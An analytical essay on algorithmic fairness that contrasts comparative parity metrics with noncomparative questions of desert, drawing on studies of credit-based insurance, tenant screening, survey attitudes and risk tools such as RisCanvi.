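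The usual measures for evaluating a system also ignore people's circumstances. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that they treat every mistake of the same type as equally harmful. Two wrongly refused loans count the same, even if one applicant wanted to pay for her education and the other wanted to buy a holiday home.

The third premise follows from the distinction between the two kinds of justice. What the bank owed Alice may depend on what she did and why, whereas a comparison requires data on the other applicants. Anyone with a table of 1,000 applicants can quickly compare the approval rates of men and women, but the table doesn't record what Alice was owed.

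### What Kiviat means by an affordance

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an object or place offers a creature. A flat surface at knee height affords sitting. It makes sitting easier, but nobody has to sit on it, and people can sit on the floor instead. Kiviat applies the idea to moral judgement. She thinks that case data make some judgements easier than others, but that the form of the data doesn't determine which judgement people reach. Someone with a spreadsheet can still ask whether anyone should go to prison for a given offence, and someone with two life stories can compare them.

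This makes her claim more believable but harder to test, since a single researcher asking a noncomparative question about a spreadsheet would not refute it. Her claim would be weaker if noncomparative questions turned out to be no harder to answer from a table than comparative ones, or if researchers with much richer information still compared groups.

### Sorting, counting and telling stories

Kiviat builds on earlier sociology about what happens when organisations sort and count things. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems, including the international classification of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Once categories are built into forms and databases, people stop noticing that anyone chose them, and they tend to overlook whatever has no category. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens wrote about commensuration,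 which means expressing different qualities in a common unit, as when a school turns a year of a student's work into a grade. Commensuration makes things easy to compare, but it discards whatever the unit doesn't capture.

Heimer (2001), in *Cases and Biographies*, drew a contrast close to Kiviat's. In organisations with established routines, staff compare a stream of cases to decide which protocol applies to each. When the routines don't fit, people turn to biography to make sense of what has happened. They then explain events by following one person or thing over time, rather than working out causes by comparing similar cases. One of Heimer's examples is the penalty phase of American capital trials. The jurors have already convicted the defendant, and his lawyers usually tell them about his life to persuade them not to sentence him to death.

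Hospitals and courts treated people as cases long before they had software, and for good reasons. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) describes a conflict between the ideal of applying rules impersonally, so that nobody gets special treatment, and the ideal of understanding each person's motives and circumstances. Schenk gives the example of someone who gets a parking ticket for being three minutes late because he was helping a friend look for her keys. A lenient warden may seem kinder than a strict, consistent one, but could be playing favourites.

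Schenk ran a survey experiment with 793 university students in Switzerland about letting AI decide criminal cases. Consistency and empathic understanding both affected how acceptable the students found it, and the effect of empathic understanding depended on how much a student valued contact and solidarity. The experiment didn't vary whether students saw defendants as cases or as stories, so it can't confirm Kiviat's argument. But it suggests that people value consistency for its own sake, and don't accept it only because the data make it easy to check.

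### Ten years for jaywalking

To show what comparisons miss, Kiviat gives the example of a place where everyone caught jaywalking gets ten years in prison. The punishment is far more than they deserve, even though they are all treated the same.

The hypothetical tool with two groups of 100 people shows why the usual metrics can't reflect this. Suppose that a flag leads to one night in jail, and that the penalty then rises to ten years in prison. The 14 people wrongly flagged would spend a total of 140 years in prison instead of 14 nights in jail. But if the change doesn't affect who would reoffend after release, the tool's predictive values and error rates stay the same, because each is one number of people divided by another and doesn't include the penalty.

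We could try to fix this by including the length of the penalty, T. The average time that a non-reoffender spends locked up is the false positive rate times T. With false positive rates of 20% and 5% and a penalty of ten years, that is two years in group A and six months in group B. The gap between the groups is

T × (FPR_A − FPR_B)

which is a year and a half here, compared with 0.15 of a night under the old penalty. So a comparative measure can register severity if the error rates are unequal. But if the tool satisfied equalised odds, the term in brackets would be zero, and the gap would be zero for any penalty at all. Individual fairness has the same limitation, since it constrains people's chances of a penalty and not how harsh the penalty is.

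Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that definitions of fairness don't establish "whether any of the available actions are acceptable in the first place". Models of bail usually assume that a judge can only release people, set bail or detain them. A court could also send reminders by text message, or pay for transport or childcare. If it detains people who would have come to court with the help of a bus ticket, the metrics can show only whether it does so equally often in each group.

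The judge who denies everyone parole satisfies some fairness metrics but not all of them. Applied to the two groups, his policy flags all 200 people. It satisfies demographic parity, and also equalised odds, since the false positive rate is 100% and the false negative rate is zero in both groups. But it fails predictive parity, because 50% of group A would reoffend and only 20% of group B. That difference between the groups isn't what the prisoners are complaining about. If the groups had the same base rate, the policy would satisfy predictive parity too, but it would be just as unjust.

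### Are all 20 definitions comparative?

As evidence that the field thinks in comparisons, Kiviat turns to the computer-science literature, including Verma and Rubin's survey of 20 definitions of fairness. They looked through six years of papers from major conferences and journals, followed up the references, and checked their list against several existing ones. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the German credit data and tested whether it treated married and divorced women differently from married and divorced men. (The data include no single women.)

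| Type of definition | Number | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 13 | Rates or average scores in two groups |
| Based on similarity | 3 | People with the same or similar attributes |
| Causal | 4 | Decisions with and without the influence of an attribute such as gender |

Five of the 20 definitions could be exceptions. One is "fairness through unawareness", which forbids a system to use gender explicitly. An inspector can check this from the list of inputs, without looking at a second applicant. It resembles Hellman's example of a right not to have the state take one's race into account. The other four are the causal definitions, which trace the paths by which gender could affect a decision. The best known, counterfactual fairness, is usually explained by asking whether a woman would have got the same decision if she had been a man. This doesn't require a second applicant,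 but it compares her with a hypothetical version of herself.

All five measure only the influence of group membership. A bank that refused every applicant would satisfy them, because gender would make no difference to its decisions. Among the 13 statistical definitions, the strict version of calibration includes a check that works within one group, but it checks whether the probabilities are right. None of the 20 definitions tests whether Alice should get the loan.

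It is a slight exaggeration to say that the field sees only comparisons. A survey of the most prominent definitions from 2018 may miss unusual or later ones. *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020) proposed a noncomparative notion of fairness three years before Kiviat's article. A follow-up, *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021), remarked that the literature had concentrated on comparative justice.

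Other reviewers have come to much the same view of the field as Kiviat. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included social scientists and statisticians, found that the idea of justice behind the prominent metrics came mostly from anti-discrimination law. These metrics test whether people who differ only in sex, ethnicity or the like get the same decisions with the same risk of error. Kuppler and colleagues complain that this often leaves out the question of who should get how much.

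### Accuracy, a noncomparative measure

Computer scientists have always reported accuracy, the share of a system's predictions that turn out to be right. It requires no comparison between groups, since it can be computed for group A without any data on group B. Someone whom a system wrongly labels a likely criminal can likewise complain about the error without mentioning anyone else.

But researchers usually classify accuracy as performance rather than fairness. Mitchell and colleagues describe the standard performance measures as the ones people use to build and choose models without considering fairness. In the approach that Fazelpour and Lipton criticise, the designer makes the system as useful as possible while meeting a parity constraint, so parity alone counts as fairness.

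In their survey, Verma and Rubin treat accuracy as a matter of fairness only when they compare it between men and women. Their classifier was correct for 68% of the men and 71% of the women, which they considered close enough to pass. Their other figures imply that about 69% of the men had good credit, so a bank could have done about as well for men by assuming that every man was a good risk.

Of the men the classifier rated as bad risks, 51% actually had good credit, compared with 37% of the women it rated that way. Verma and Rubin count this as a failure of fairness because the two figures differ. The classifier would have passed this test if the figure for women had also been 51%, even though it would have been wrong about more of those women.

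How we describe accuracy affects how we think about trade-offs. When a designer gives up some accuracy to achieve parity, people often describe this as sacrificing performance for fairness. If accuracy is also part of what each applicant is owed, the designer may be trading one kind of justice for another. With each extra wrong refusal, the bank loses a customer and wrongs a person who would have repaid.

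Accuracy is only part of what Kiviat finds missing. Everyone in her example did jaywalk. A camera that identified jaywalkers with 100% accuracy would have equal error rates in every group, but the people it identified would still spend ten years in prison.

Accuracy is also a problem for her explanation. It is computed from the same rows and columns as the parity metrics, and it is easier to compute because it requires only one group. So the form of the data can't explain why researchers call a gap in accuracy unfair but call low accuracy poor performance. A better explanation is that the field, like Ben-David and colleagues, follows a convention of applying "fair" only to comparisons.

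### Noncomparative rules that need only one row

Some noncomparative rules are easy to apply to a spreadsheet. Kuppler and colleagues discuss public agencies that support jobseekers. Under a principle of sufficiency, an agency would help anyone whose resources fall below a set threshold, so an official would need only one number from a jobseeker's record to apply the rule.

Kuppler and colleagues also class the principle of priority as noncomparative. It holds that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, regardless of how others are doing. An agency that can't afford to help everyone will still have to rank people, though. They even state the principle of desert as a rule about a recorded attribute, suggesting that an agency might allocate support according to jobseekers' past contributions to public welfare.

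So noncomparative questions need a narrative only when they are about blame or merit, where the answer depends on what a person meant to do and the difficulties he faced. Kiviat's argument is most convincing for these questions. But comparative justice can need the same facts. Two burglars may deserve different sentences if one of them was stealing food for his children, and records that leave out motives are a poor guide to whether the burglars are alike.

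A table makes it easy to compare rates between groups, which is a much narrower task than assessing comparative justice. The comparison is easy largely because researchers can make it without deciding what anyone deserves. Verma and Rubin's classifier gave a good rating to 81% of the men and 75% of the women, and the researchers could report that gap without working out how many men or women ought to get loans. A noncomparative measure requires someone to specify the right answer first, such as the income that counts as enough or the sentence that fits the crime, and neither a table nor a collection of life stories would settle that.

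Organisations can also build noncomparative judgements into the records themselves. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of bankruptcies, which disappear from American credit reports after seven or ten years, depending on the type. They also mention a pretrial tool whose developers stopped counting missed court dates once a certain time had passed. These rules reflect a view about how long someone's past should count against them. They apply to each person regardless of how others fare and require only a date.

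Researchers can even use numbers to ask whether a penalty is justified at all. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a study of pretrial detention in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify such people.

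Their study used no defendant's life story and didn't compare racial groups. But it weighed the costs and benefits of detention, and someone who thinks the state should never jail people for crimes they haven't committed would object to the study whatever its results.

This suggests that missing narratives are part of the problem, but that agreeing on a standard is the greater difficulty. It doesn't refute a claim about affordances, since Kiviat allows that people can put case data to other uses.

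### Law, mathematics and moral intuition

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, agrees with Kiviat about what is missing but explains the field's focus differently. He writes that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, we would still have to decide whether it is just to jail people for what they might do. Some object that the state fails to give any defendant what it owes him, and others object to the effects on whole communities. Narayanan thinks these questions got less attention because comparisons appealed to many groups, each for its own reasons.

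Computer scientists and statisticians could treat parity as a well-defined mathematical problem and solve it without studying the courts or companies that used the software. Legal scholars could ask how well-established rules against discrimination in employment and credit should apply to automated decisions, and businesses wanted to avoid being sued under those rules. Journalists could rely on their readers' moral intuitions. Scholars argued at length about whether unequal error rates mattered, but much of the public seemed to find ProPublica's figures obviously unfair. Narayanan thinks people react less strongly to other serious wrongs, such as the lack of a proper way to appeal.

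There were strategic reasons too. Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality found that biased software brought new attention to old problems. Bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions. Some advocates hoped that treating redistribution as a technical matter would keep it out of partisan politics. Narayanan considers this an illusion, because someone still has to decide how much inequality to correct. Companies found requests to adjust an algorithm less threatening than demands for deeper reform, and adopted the language of fairness.

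The mathematical reason overlaps with Kiviat's, since parity is a clean problem partly because the people are already in rows and columns. The legal reason also explains the choice of groups, which Kiviat's doesn't. A spreadsheet makes it equally easy to compare people by any column, but Verma and Rubin, who had 20 attributes to choose from, tested for differences by gender.

Fazelpour and Lipton observe that the groups are nearly always categories such as race, sex and religion, and that the field calls them "protected" groups after American civil rights law. If a manager marks an employee down for her height or weight when neither affects her work, the employee has a comparative complaint, but a metric that compares only protected groups will miss it. Kuppler and colleagues similarly ask why people with different levels of education should face different risks of a wrong prediction.

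The history also suggests that law mattered. Employers, schools and insurers kept standardized records on people long before anyone proposed a fairness metric. Researchers began to argue over how to define a fair test in the 1960s, the decade when the United States passed the Civil Rights Act. If such records were enough to produce fairness metrics, we might expect the metrics to have appeared earlier.

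Neither Narayanan nor Kiviat has measured how much each cause contributed. Narayanan speaks from experience in the field and says there is probably no single answer, while Kiviat infers the influence of the data from what researchers wrote. Both could be right, but their explanations suggest different remedies. Collecting better information about people's circumstances should help if the records are the main obstacle. If law and business incentives matter more, a bank could have that information for every applicant and still report only approval rates by race and sex.

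### Stories can hide bias

Kiviat concedes that stories can hide bias too. The teller chooses what to include, and the listener may find some people's explanations easier to believe than others'. In her later study of tenant screening with Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon, which Jotwell reviewed in 2026, landlords more easily overlooked problems they could explain with a familiar story.

This kind of bias is hard to detect in one decision, because either a sympathetic or a suspicious explanation may well be true. Finding it requires comparing many decisions, which usually means treating the people as cases again. ProPublica's reporters could tell readers about a young woman and a child's bicycle, but they needed a table of thousands of defendants to show that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

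## What do people object to when they are judged by their data?

Kiviat's argument about cases and narratives implies that people who object to a decision system will tell stories that the records leave out. She had already seen this happen in American debates over credit scores, but those debates helped her form the argument, so they are more useful as an example of it than as a test. She has since studied how the public and landlords judge people's data.

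### Credit scores and car insurance

Lenders use credit scores, which summarize a person's borrowing history, to predict who will repay. Since the early 1990s, American car insurers have used a version of these scores to predict who will file claims. They defend this with the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that each customer should pay what the insurer expects them to cost. Regulators broadly accept the principle, and within a few years most also accepted that the scores predicted claims, but the argument over whether insurers should use them continued for decades.

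In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from debates among regulators and legislators. Policymakers kept asking two questions that don't matter under actuarial fairness: why low scores are associated with more claims, and why people have low scores.

The industry's answer to the first question was that people who are careless with money are careless with their cars. Some policymakers had another theory, which depends on the difference between an accident and a claim:

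P(claim) = P(accident) × P(claim | accident)

Suppose two drivers each have a 10% chance of an accident this year. One can't afford repairs and claims after 80% of accidents. The other pays for small repairs herself and claims after 40%. The first driver has an 8% chance of filing a claim and the second has a 4% chance, although they drive equally well. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, said in 2009 that brokers told richer customers not to claim for a few hundred dollars' damage, but that someone on the minimum wage had to claim. At a congressional hearing the next year, a witness admitted that he had seen no study showing that credit scores predict accidents.

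Policymakers were generally willing to let irresponsible people pay more, but many didn't think anyone deserved to pay more for being poor. So the same correlation could seem fair or unfair depending on what they thought caused it.

Most of the stories concerned the second question. David Woodward, a Michigan legislator, told a 2002 hearing about his grandparents, who had paid cash for everything and so had little credit history. Georgia's insurance commissioner asked how a blank entry for the amount owed could count against a customer when the lender had failed to fill it in. Kiviat's 2023 article on cases and narratives adds that state attorneys general and others objected to counting medical debt, because patients rarely choose to run it up and may even be unconscious at the time.

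Some proposals to help people without credit scores met the same kind of objection. Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, reports that about 45 million Americans had no credit file or one too thin or old to score. Lenders, regulators and scoring companies wanted to add records such as utility payments so these people could get loans. But consumer advocates worried about poor families who put off paying a high winter heating bill, intending to pay it in spring.

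None of these complaints depends on how another customer was treated. Woodward's grandparents could have made theirs even if every other driver in Michigan had paid the higher price too. Kiviat also describes such objections as about false equivalence, because a score can't distinguish someone who lost her job from someone who ignores his bills. This objection isn't comparative by Hellman's test of what we have to look at to decide whether the treatment was wrong, although it sounds comparative, because the facts about the woman who lost her job are enough.

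Complaints about race did compare people. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, reported that more than a quarter of the African Americans in its sample had insurance scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% in the top tenth. Defenders replied that the scores predicted claims within every racial group. Critics argued that if predatory lending and exclusion from ordinary credit had lowered Black customers' scores, those customers couldn't deserve higher prices for what other people had done to them. Part of the alleged wrong was therefore noncomparative, even though the evidence was a gap between groups.

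### What legislators were willing to change

The states found it easier to act on the noncomparative complaints. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, wrote a model law that 29 states adopted in whole or part. It required insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit had suffered because of events such as serious illness, identity theft or the loss of a job. The exceptions also covered divorce and military deployment, which people at least partly choose, so the legislators were excusing respectable choices as well as bad luck. They discussed the effect of credit scores on minorities and people with low incomes, but left it out of the model law.

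This reverses the pattern in computer science, where researchers measured gaps between groups and gave little attention to what people deserve. Part of the reason may be practical. An insurer can cancel a surcharge when a customer brings a letter proving she lost her job. It can't remove the influence of race or income as easily, because many of the habits recorded in a credit file are correlated with them.

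Legislators also found it easier to excuse people with low scores than to take discounts away from people with high ones. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $800 a year and the other half cost $1,200. Charging everyone $1,000 would save each customer in the second half $200, but it would cost each customer in the first half $200 more. When Oregon voters looked likely to pass a ban on credit-based pricing in 2006, the industry spent $5 million campaigning against it. Kiviat found that insurers could turn the public against such bans by arguing that people with good scores shouldn't subsidise people with bad ones. This argument also appeals to what people deserve, but nobody seems to have asked whether people had good scores because of luck.

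Her documents record what people said in public while trying to persuade each other, and she acknowledges that their motives may have been different. Car insurance is also unusual because regulators can see how companies set prices, and companies must tell customers when a credit record has raised their premium. In most industries, outsiders wouldn't know enough to raise such objections.

### Which data do Americans think it fair to use?

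Policymakers might object to the use of personal data more readily than the people they represent. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate* (2021), Kiviat commissioned a February 2019 YouGov survey of 1,095 American adults. She asked how fair it would be for a car insurer to use 16 kinds of personal data to predict claims, and for a lender to use them to predict missed repayments. She also told respondents that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every kind helped to predict the outcome. This probably made them more willing to accept the data.

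Respondents still distinguished sharply between kinds of data. About three quarters thought it fair for insurers to use accident histories and for lenders to use rent payments. About as many thought it unfair for insurers to use grocery purchases or for lenders to use race. They were split on other data. For example, 36% thought it fair for a lender to consider how many addresses someone had in the past five years, and 37% thought it unfair.

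Their answers also depended on who would use the data:

| Data | Fair for a car insurer to use | Fair for a lender to use |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |

Web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases came at the bottom of both lists, next to race and sex. Some sociologists had instead expected people to be comfortable with data about behaviour, since we hold people responsible for what they do.

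Kiviat asked everyone to explain their ratings for past addresses, and asked between 174 and 194 people about each of six other kinds of data. Those who thought a use fair mostly said that the data were related to the outcome. They reasoned from experience, for example that someone who doesn't pay the cable bill probably won't repay a loan, and seldom relied on the statistics she had told them about. Others went further and took the data as a sign of character, reasoning that a person who is responsible with credit would also be a responsible driver.

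Respondents most often objected that one category covered people who had done morally different things. Some people move because they are evicted, others for a better job or because the military transfers them. Half of the respondents thought it fair for an insurer to track hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30% thought the same about the time of day someone drives. One respondent pointed out that someone out at night might be working a late shift or dealing drugs.

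This objection resembles the comparative rule that people who differ in relevant respects should be treated differently. But a nurse who pays more because she drives home at 3 a.m. could complain without mentioning drug dealers. She needs a chance to explain why she was on the road.

Kiviat's survey gave respondents no figures on who would end up paying more. A few mentioned minorities or the poor without being prompted, but we can't conclude that the others didn't care. She also says which explanations were common without giving counts, so we don't know how much more often respondents gave those explanations than others.

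### How landlords make exceptions

Unlike survey respondents, landlords have apartments to fill, and many of their applicants have something bad on file. In *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (*American Journal of Sociology*, January 2026), Kiviat, the law professor Sara Sternberg Greene and the sociologist Hesu Yoon studied how landlords deal with this.

Researchers interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions around Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. They chose some at random from rental websites, then recruited others who were harder to find, including small owner-operators and senior executives, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Executives made up a little over a fifth of the sample, according to Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025), and some of them worked for companies that sell screening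 software.

Landlords who hold out for perfect records risk having empty apartments, so landlords of all kinds were willing to make exceptions. Their reasons were similar. They overlooked a problem more readily if they thought the applicant wasn't at fault, had reformed, or had done something irrelevant to renting. One landlord disliked drunk driving but couldn't see how it would affect someone's life in an apartment complex.

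Landlords differed in how they made exceptions. Smaller landlords mostly decided case by case. If a credit report showed a repossessed car, they might phone the applicant and ask what had happened. Jotwell reports that a persuasive explanation could win them over even when the applicant had a serious-looking criminal record.

Larger landlords mostly screened by algorithm, which here means rules they agreed in advance with a screening company and applied to everybody. They had to decide which problems to overlook before seeing any applicant, and then overlook them every time. Kiviat calls these allowances "systematic exceptions" because they cover a category of people at once.

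Medical debt is the clearest example. Landlords told the researchers that sick people have to get treatment and that hospitals are notorious for overcharging. Some screening companies told large landlords that medical debt helped predict missed rent, but the landlords had them leave it out, giving up some accuracy for an exception that seemed right to them. Many landlords also overlooked student debt because they admired people for getting an education. They became more willing to forgive foreclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, once people blamed predatory lenders for them.

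Landlords were much less sympathetic to credit card debt, which they took as a sign of irresponsibility. But Greene points out that people who fall ill often put the costs on a credit card and then fall behind on payments because they can't work. Two patients with the same illness and the same bills may therefore get different answers from landlords because one owes money to a hospital and the other to a bank. Landlords made an exception for medical debt because they thought patients didn't deserve to suffer for their debts, but the exception created a comparative injustice between patients.

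### Why innocent tenants with eviction records lose out

An eviction record can also have an innocent explanation. *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), a briefing from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American civil rights coalition, explains that landlords can file to evict a tenant for any reason, lawful or not. When a landlord won't make repairs, advisers regularly tell tenants to withhold rent until the landlord fixes the problem or takes them to court, where they can ask a judge to order the repairs. Even if the court dismisses the case, the filing can appear in background checks for years. In an experiment reported in *Which Information Matters* (So, 2022), landlords confused filings like these with actual evictions.

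Suppose ten applicants have an eviction filing. Three of them withheld rent over a broken boiler, and seven just stopped paying. A small landlord can phone all ten and try to work out which three to accept. A landlord who uses a rule has only the records, and if they look the same, must accept or reject all ten. The landlords in the study who screened by algorithm wouldn't make an exception for innocent tenants, because an exception would also let in the worst ones.

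An abstract for the NYU Furman Center's *Furman Center Spring Speaker Series* (2024) concludes that exceptions in algorithms benefit only applicants whose circumstances are both widely understood and visible in institutional records. Medical debt meets both requirements because the people who write the rules know why it is excusable, and the records separate it from other problems. The tenants with the broken boiler also have a good explanation, but the record doesn't distinguish them from anyone else whose landlord went to court.

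Better records would help some of these tenants. If every filing showed how the case ended, a landlord could ignore the ones that courts had dismissed. But someone would have to collect the information, and a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the tenant did nothing wrong.

### Do algorithms shut out stories?

The study supports Kiviat's view that something is lost when organisations treat people as cases. Once a large landlord had set the rules, an applicant's own account made little difference. One interviewee described turning away someone who had left an abusive relationship with debts and two children. The interviewee felt sorry for the applicant, but said that fair housing laws required the same screening for everybody, and so used a comparative standard as the reason for not asking what this applicant deserved. Yet some large landlords would accept certain bad records in return for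 a double deposit, so applicants with savings could get an exception that a good explanation would not have secured.

But the study also shows that algorithms can take account of people's stories if somebody thought of them beforehand. Landlords wrote the rules with typical people in mind, such as the graduate struggling with student loans or the former drug dealer who has turned his life around. Karen Levy, a sociologist who commented on the study, says it corrects the common belief that algorithms leave no room for circumstances. Jotwell's reviewer, Ari Waldman, adds that executives know a narrow range of stories, which tend to benefit people like themselves.

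The law can influence which stories landlords find convincing. Several Californian cities forbid landlords to consider criminal records. San Jose has no such ordinance, but many of the Californian landlords said they ignored the records, some for legal reasons and others because they thought people who had served their time shouldn't be punished further. Greene suspects that such laws make people wonder why lawmakers passed them, and that similar laws on debt might also change attitudes. *Getting to Home* (2024), a companion article by Greene and her colleagues, attributes the difference between large and small landlords partly to their views of what the law requires.

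Applicants may be no better off with small landlords who listen, because those who explain themselves may have to answer for other people's prejudices as well as for their own record. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021) summarises a study of 157 landlords in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington. Renters there often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial and ethnic stereotypes before landlords would see them as good tenants.

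The 88 interviews show how landlords explain their decisions, but landlords may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are, so we can't determine from the interviews which kind of landlord is fairer. Researchers would have to follow actual applications to find out whether an applicant with an eviction record has a better chance with a small landlord or a large one.

### Life stories in courts and banks

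In the 1980s the United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines to make punishments for similar crimes more uniform. Judges use a rubric to classify both the crime and the defendant's criminal record. Kiviat (2023) uses the guidelines as an example of treating people as cases.

She cites Lynch (2017), who found that judges, lawyers and other court officials pushed back against the rubric by telling stories about defendants' lives. They described where a defendant had come from and where he was heading to argue for the sentence they thought he deserved. Some stories were about redemption, but others portrayed the defendant as incorrigible, which gives a judge a reason to be harsher.

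Lenders do something similar with credit scores. Kiviat describes a 2007 study by Moulton, who found that lenders often tried to learn the story behind a low or middling score. They also took punctuality and good manners as signs of character. Lenders might learn something about an applicant this way, but they might also favor people who know how to behave in a bank.

### Experiments on how algorithms treat groups

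In most of these studies, people explain their views in their own words. Experiments can show which features of a system change people's judgements, though many have focused on comparisons between groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In one about bail, people preferred algorithms with equal false positive rates across groups. In another, about predicting child maltreatment, they preferred what amounts to equalised odds. But in studies of loans, people preferred decisions that took account of how likely each applicant was to repay, which is closer to judging what the applicant's own record merits.

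Lima and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 1,193 participants in total. One was about an algorithm that scored job applicants on their CVs and cover letters, and the other was about one that scored defendants on their charges and criminal records. Some participants read that, among people with similar qualifications or records, the algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups. Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it treated people equally whatever their group. A fourth set read nothing about how it treated different groups. The descriptions didn't name any groups.

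Participants of every political leaning, race and gender liked the equal algorithm and condemned the one that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about the one that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as highly as the equal algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, racial minorities liked it and the racial majority didn't.

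Some participants first read about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, but this made no difference to their views of the algorithms. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. People may agree that an algorithm should help those society has wronged but disagree about which people those are.

These results may not show that people care about comparisons between groups. An applicant who loses out because an algorithm favours the privileged can complain that someone equally qualified did better, and also that the company considered something irrelevant to the job. Only the first complaint is comparative, and participants who condemned the algorithm could have had either in mind.

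The liberals' answers help a little in telling the two complaints apart. An algorithm that favours marginalised groups also uses group membership, so liberals who objected to any use of group membership should have disliked that algorithm too. On average they didn't, at least in hiring. The conservatives' answers don't help, because both complaints apply equally to the two algorithms they disliked.

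### Relevance, desert or group gaps?

The studies so far don't establish which of these considerations people weigh most heavily, but they show that no single one explains all the objections. In Kiviat's survey, more than twice as many people accepted the use of speeding tickets by insurers as by lenders. Blame alone can't explain that difference, because the driver is equally to blame for the ticket in both cases. Statistical relevance can't explain all the objections either, since large landlords ignored medical debt even after hearing that it predicted missed rent.

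Relevance and desert are hard to separate, though. People may think that a reckless driver deserves to pay more for insurance but not for a loan, so relevance is part of how they judge desert. People who dislike what a company would do with data may also persuade themselves that the data are irrelevant. Kiviat asked for reasons only after people had given their ratings, so some reasons could be rationalisations.

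Gaps between groups are even harder to weigh against the other two concerns. Kiviat left them out of her survey, and Lima and colleagues varied how an algorithm treated groups but not how relevant its data were or whether anyone was to blame for a bad record. All three concerns came up in the debates over car insurance, but the complaints that led to new rules may have been the easiest to act on rather than the ones people felt most strongly about.

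An experiment could vary all three at once. Participants would read about an insurer that charges some drivers more because of something in their data. The data could be closely related to driving, like hard braking, or distantly related, like frequent house moves. The driver could be to blame for the record or have a good excuse, such as braking to avoid a child or moving to care for a parent. The higher prices could fall equally on Black and white drivers, or mostly on Black drivers. Two versions of each feature would make eight descriptions, and comparing their average ratings would show how much each feature mattered.

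The same experiment could show whether the features affect each other. Kiviat suggests that people might object to data that seem relevant and morally clear-cut if they learn that using the data leads to racially unequal outcomes. She also suggests that they might accept data that seem irrelevant if using the data would let more people get loans or insurance.

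## What wrongs can a system commit while treating every group equally?

People object to decision systems that use irrelevant data or impose undeserved penalties, as well as to gaps between groups. A system can do both of the first two things and still pass the usual comparisons between groups, and the simplest example is a tool that doesn't work.

### Tools that don't work

Suppose a tool ignores everything about the defendants and flags them at random, each with probability q. It flags a share q of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It also flags a share q of the people who would reoffend and a share q of those who wouldn't, so in every group

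FPR = q and FNR = 1 − q

and the tool satisfies equalised odds. It even satisfies individual fairness, because everyone has the same chance of a flag.

Predictive parity is the exception. The flagged people are a random sample of their group, so the share of flags that are right is simply the group's base rate. With q = 0.3, the two groups of 100 people from the earlier example would on average look like this:

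| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 15 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 15 of 50 = 30% | 24 of 80 = 30% |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 35 of 50 = 70% | 14 of 20 = 70% |
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 50% | 20% |

Like the policy of denying everyone parole, the random tool fails predictive parity only because the groups have different base rates.

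A better test is whether flagged people reoffend more often than unflagged people within a single group. In group A, 15 of the 30 flagged people would reoffend, as would 35 of the 70 unflagged people. Both rates are 50%, so the flags don't help predict who will reoffend. This is a test of validity, the degree to which a tool measures or predicts what it is supposed to.

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to validity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to inform decisions such as parole. Of the 1,881 people in the test data, all released in 2019, 29% reoffended and went back to prison within five years. RisCanvi's predictions were right for 71.5% of them, but a tool that never flagged anyone would have been right for 71%. RisCanvi flagged only 16% of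 the reoffenders, and it correctly left 95% of the non-reoffenders unflagged. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 55%. Random flagging scores 50% on that measure, whatever share of people it flags.

Narayanan writes that bias audits have become standard and a selling point among companies that sell hiring software, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. He cites a 2021 investigation by Harlan and Schnuck of Retorio, a tool that analyses videos of job candidates. Digitally adding a bookshelf to the background of a video, or glasses to the candidate's face, gave the same performance a much higher score.

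An audit that compared men's and women's average scores would miss the effect of a bookshelf in the background if men and women were equally likely to sit in front of one. The test gives an employer good reason to ask how well Retorio's scores predict performance overall, though it didn't measure this.

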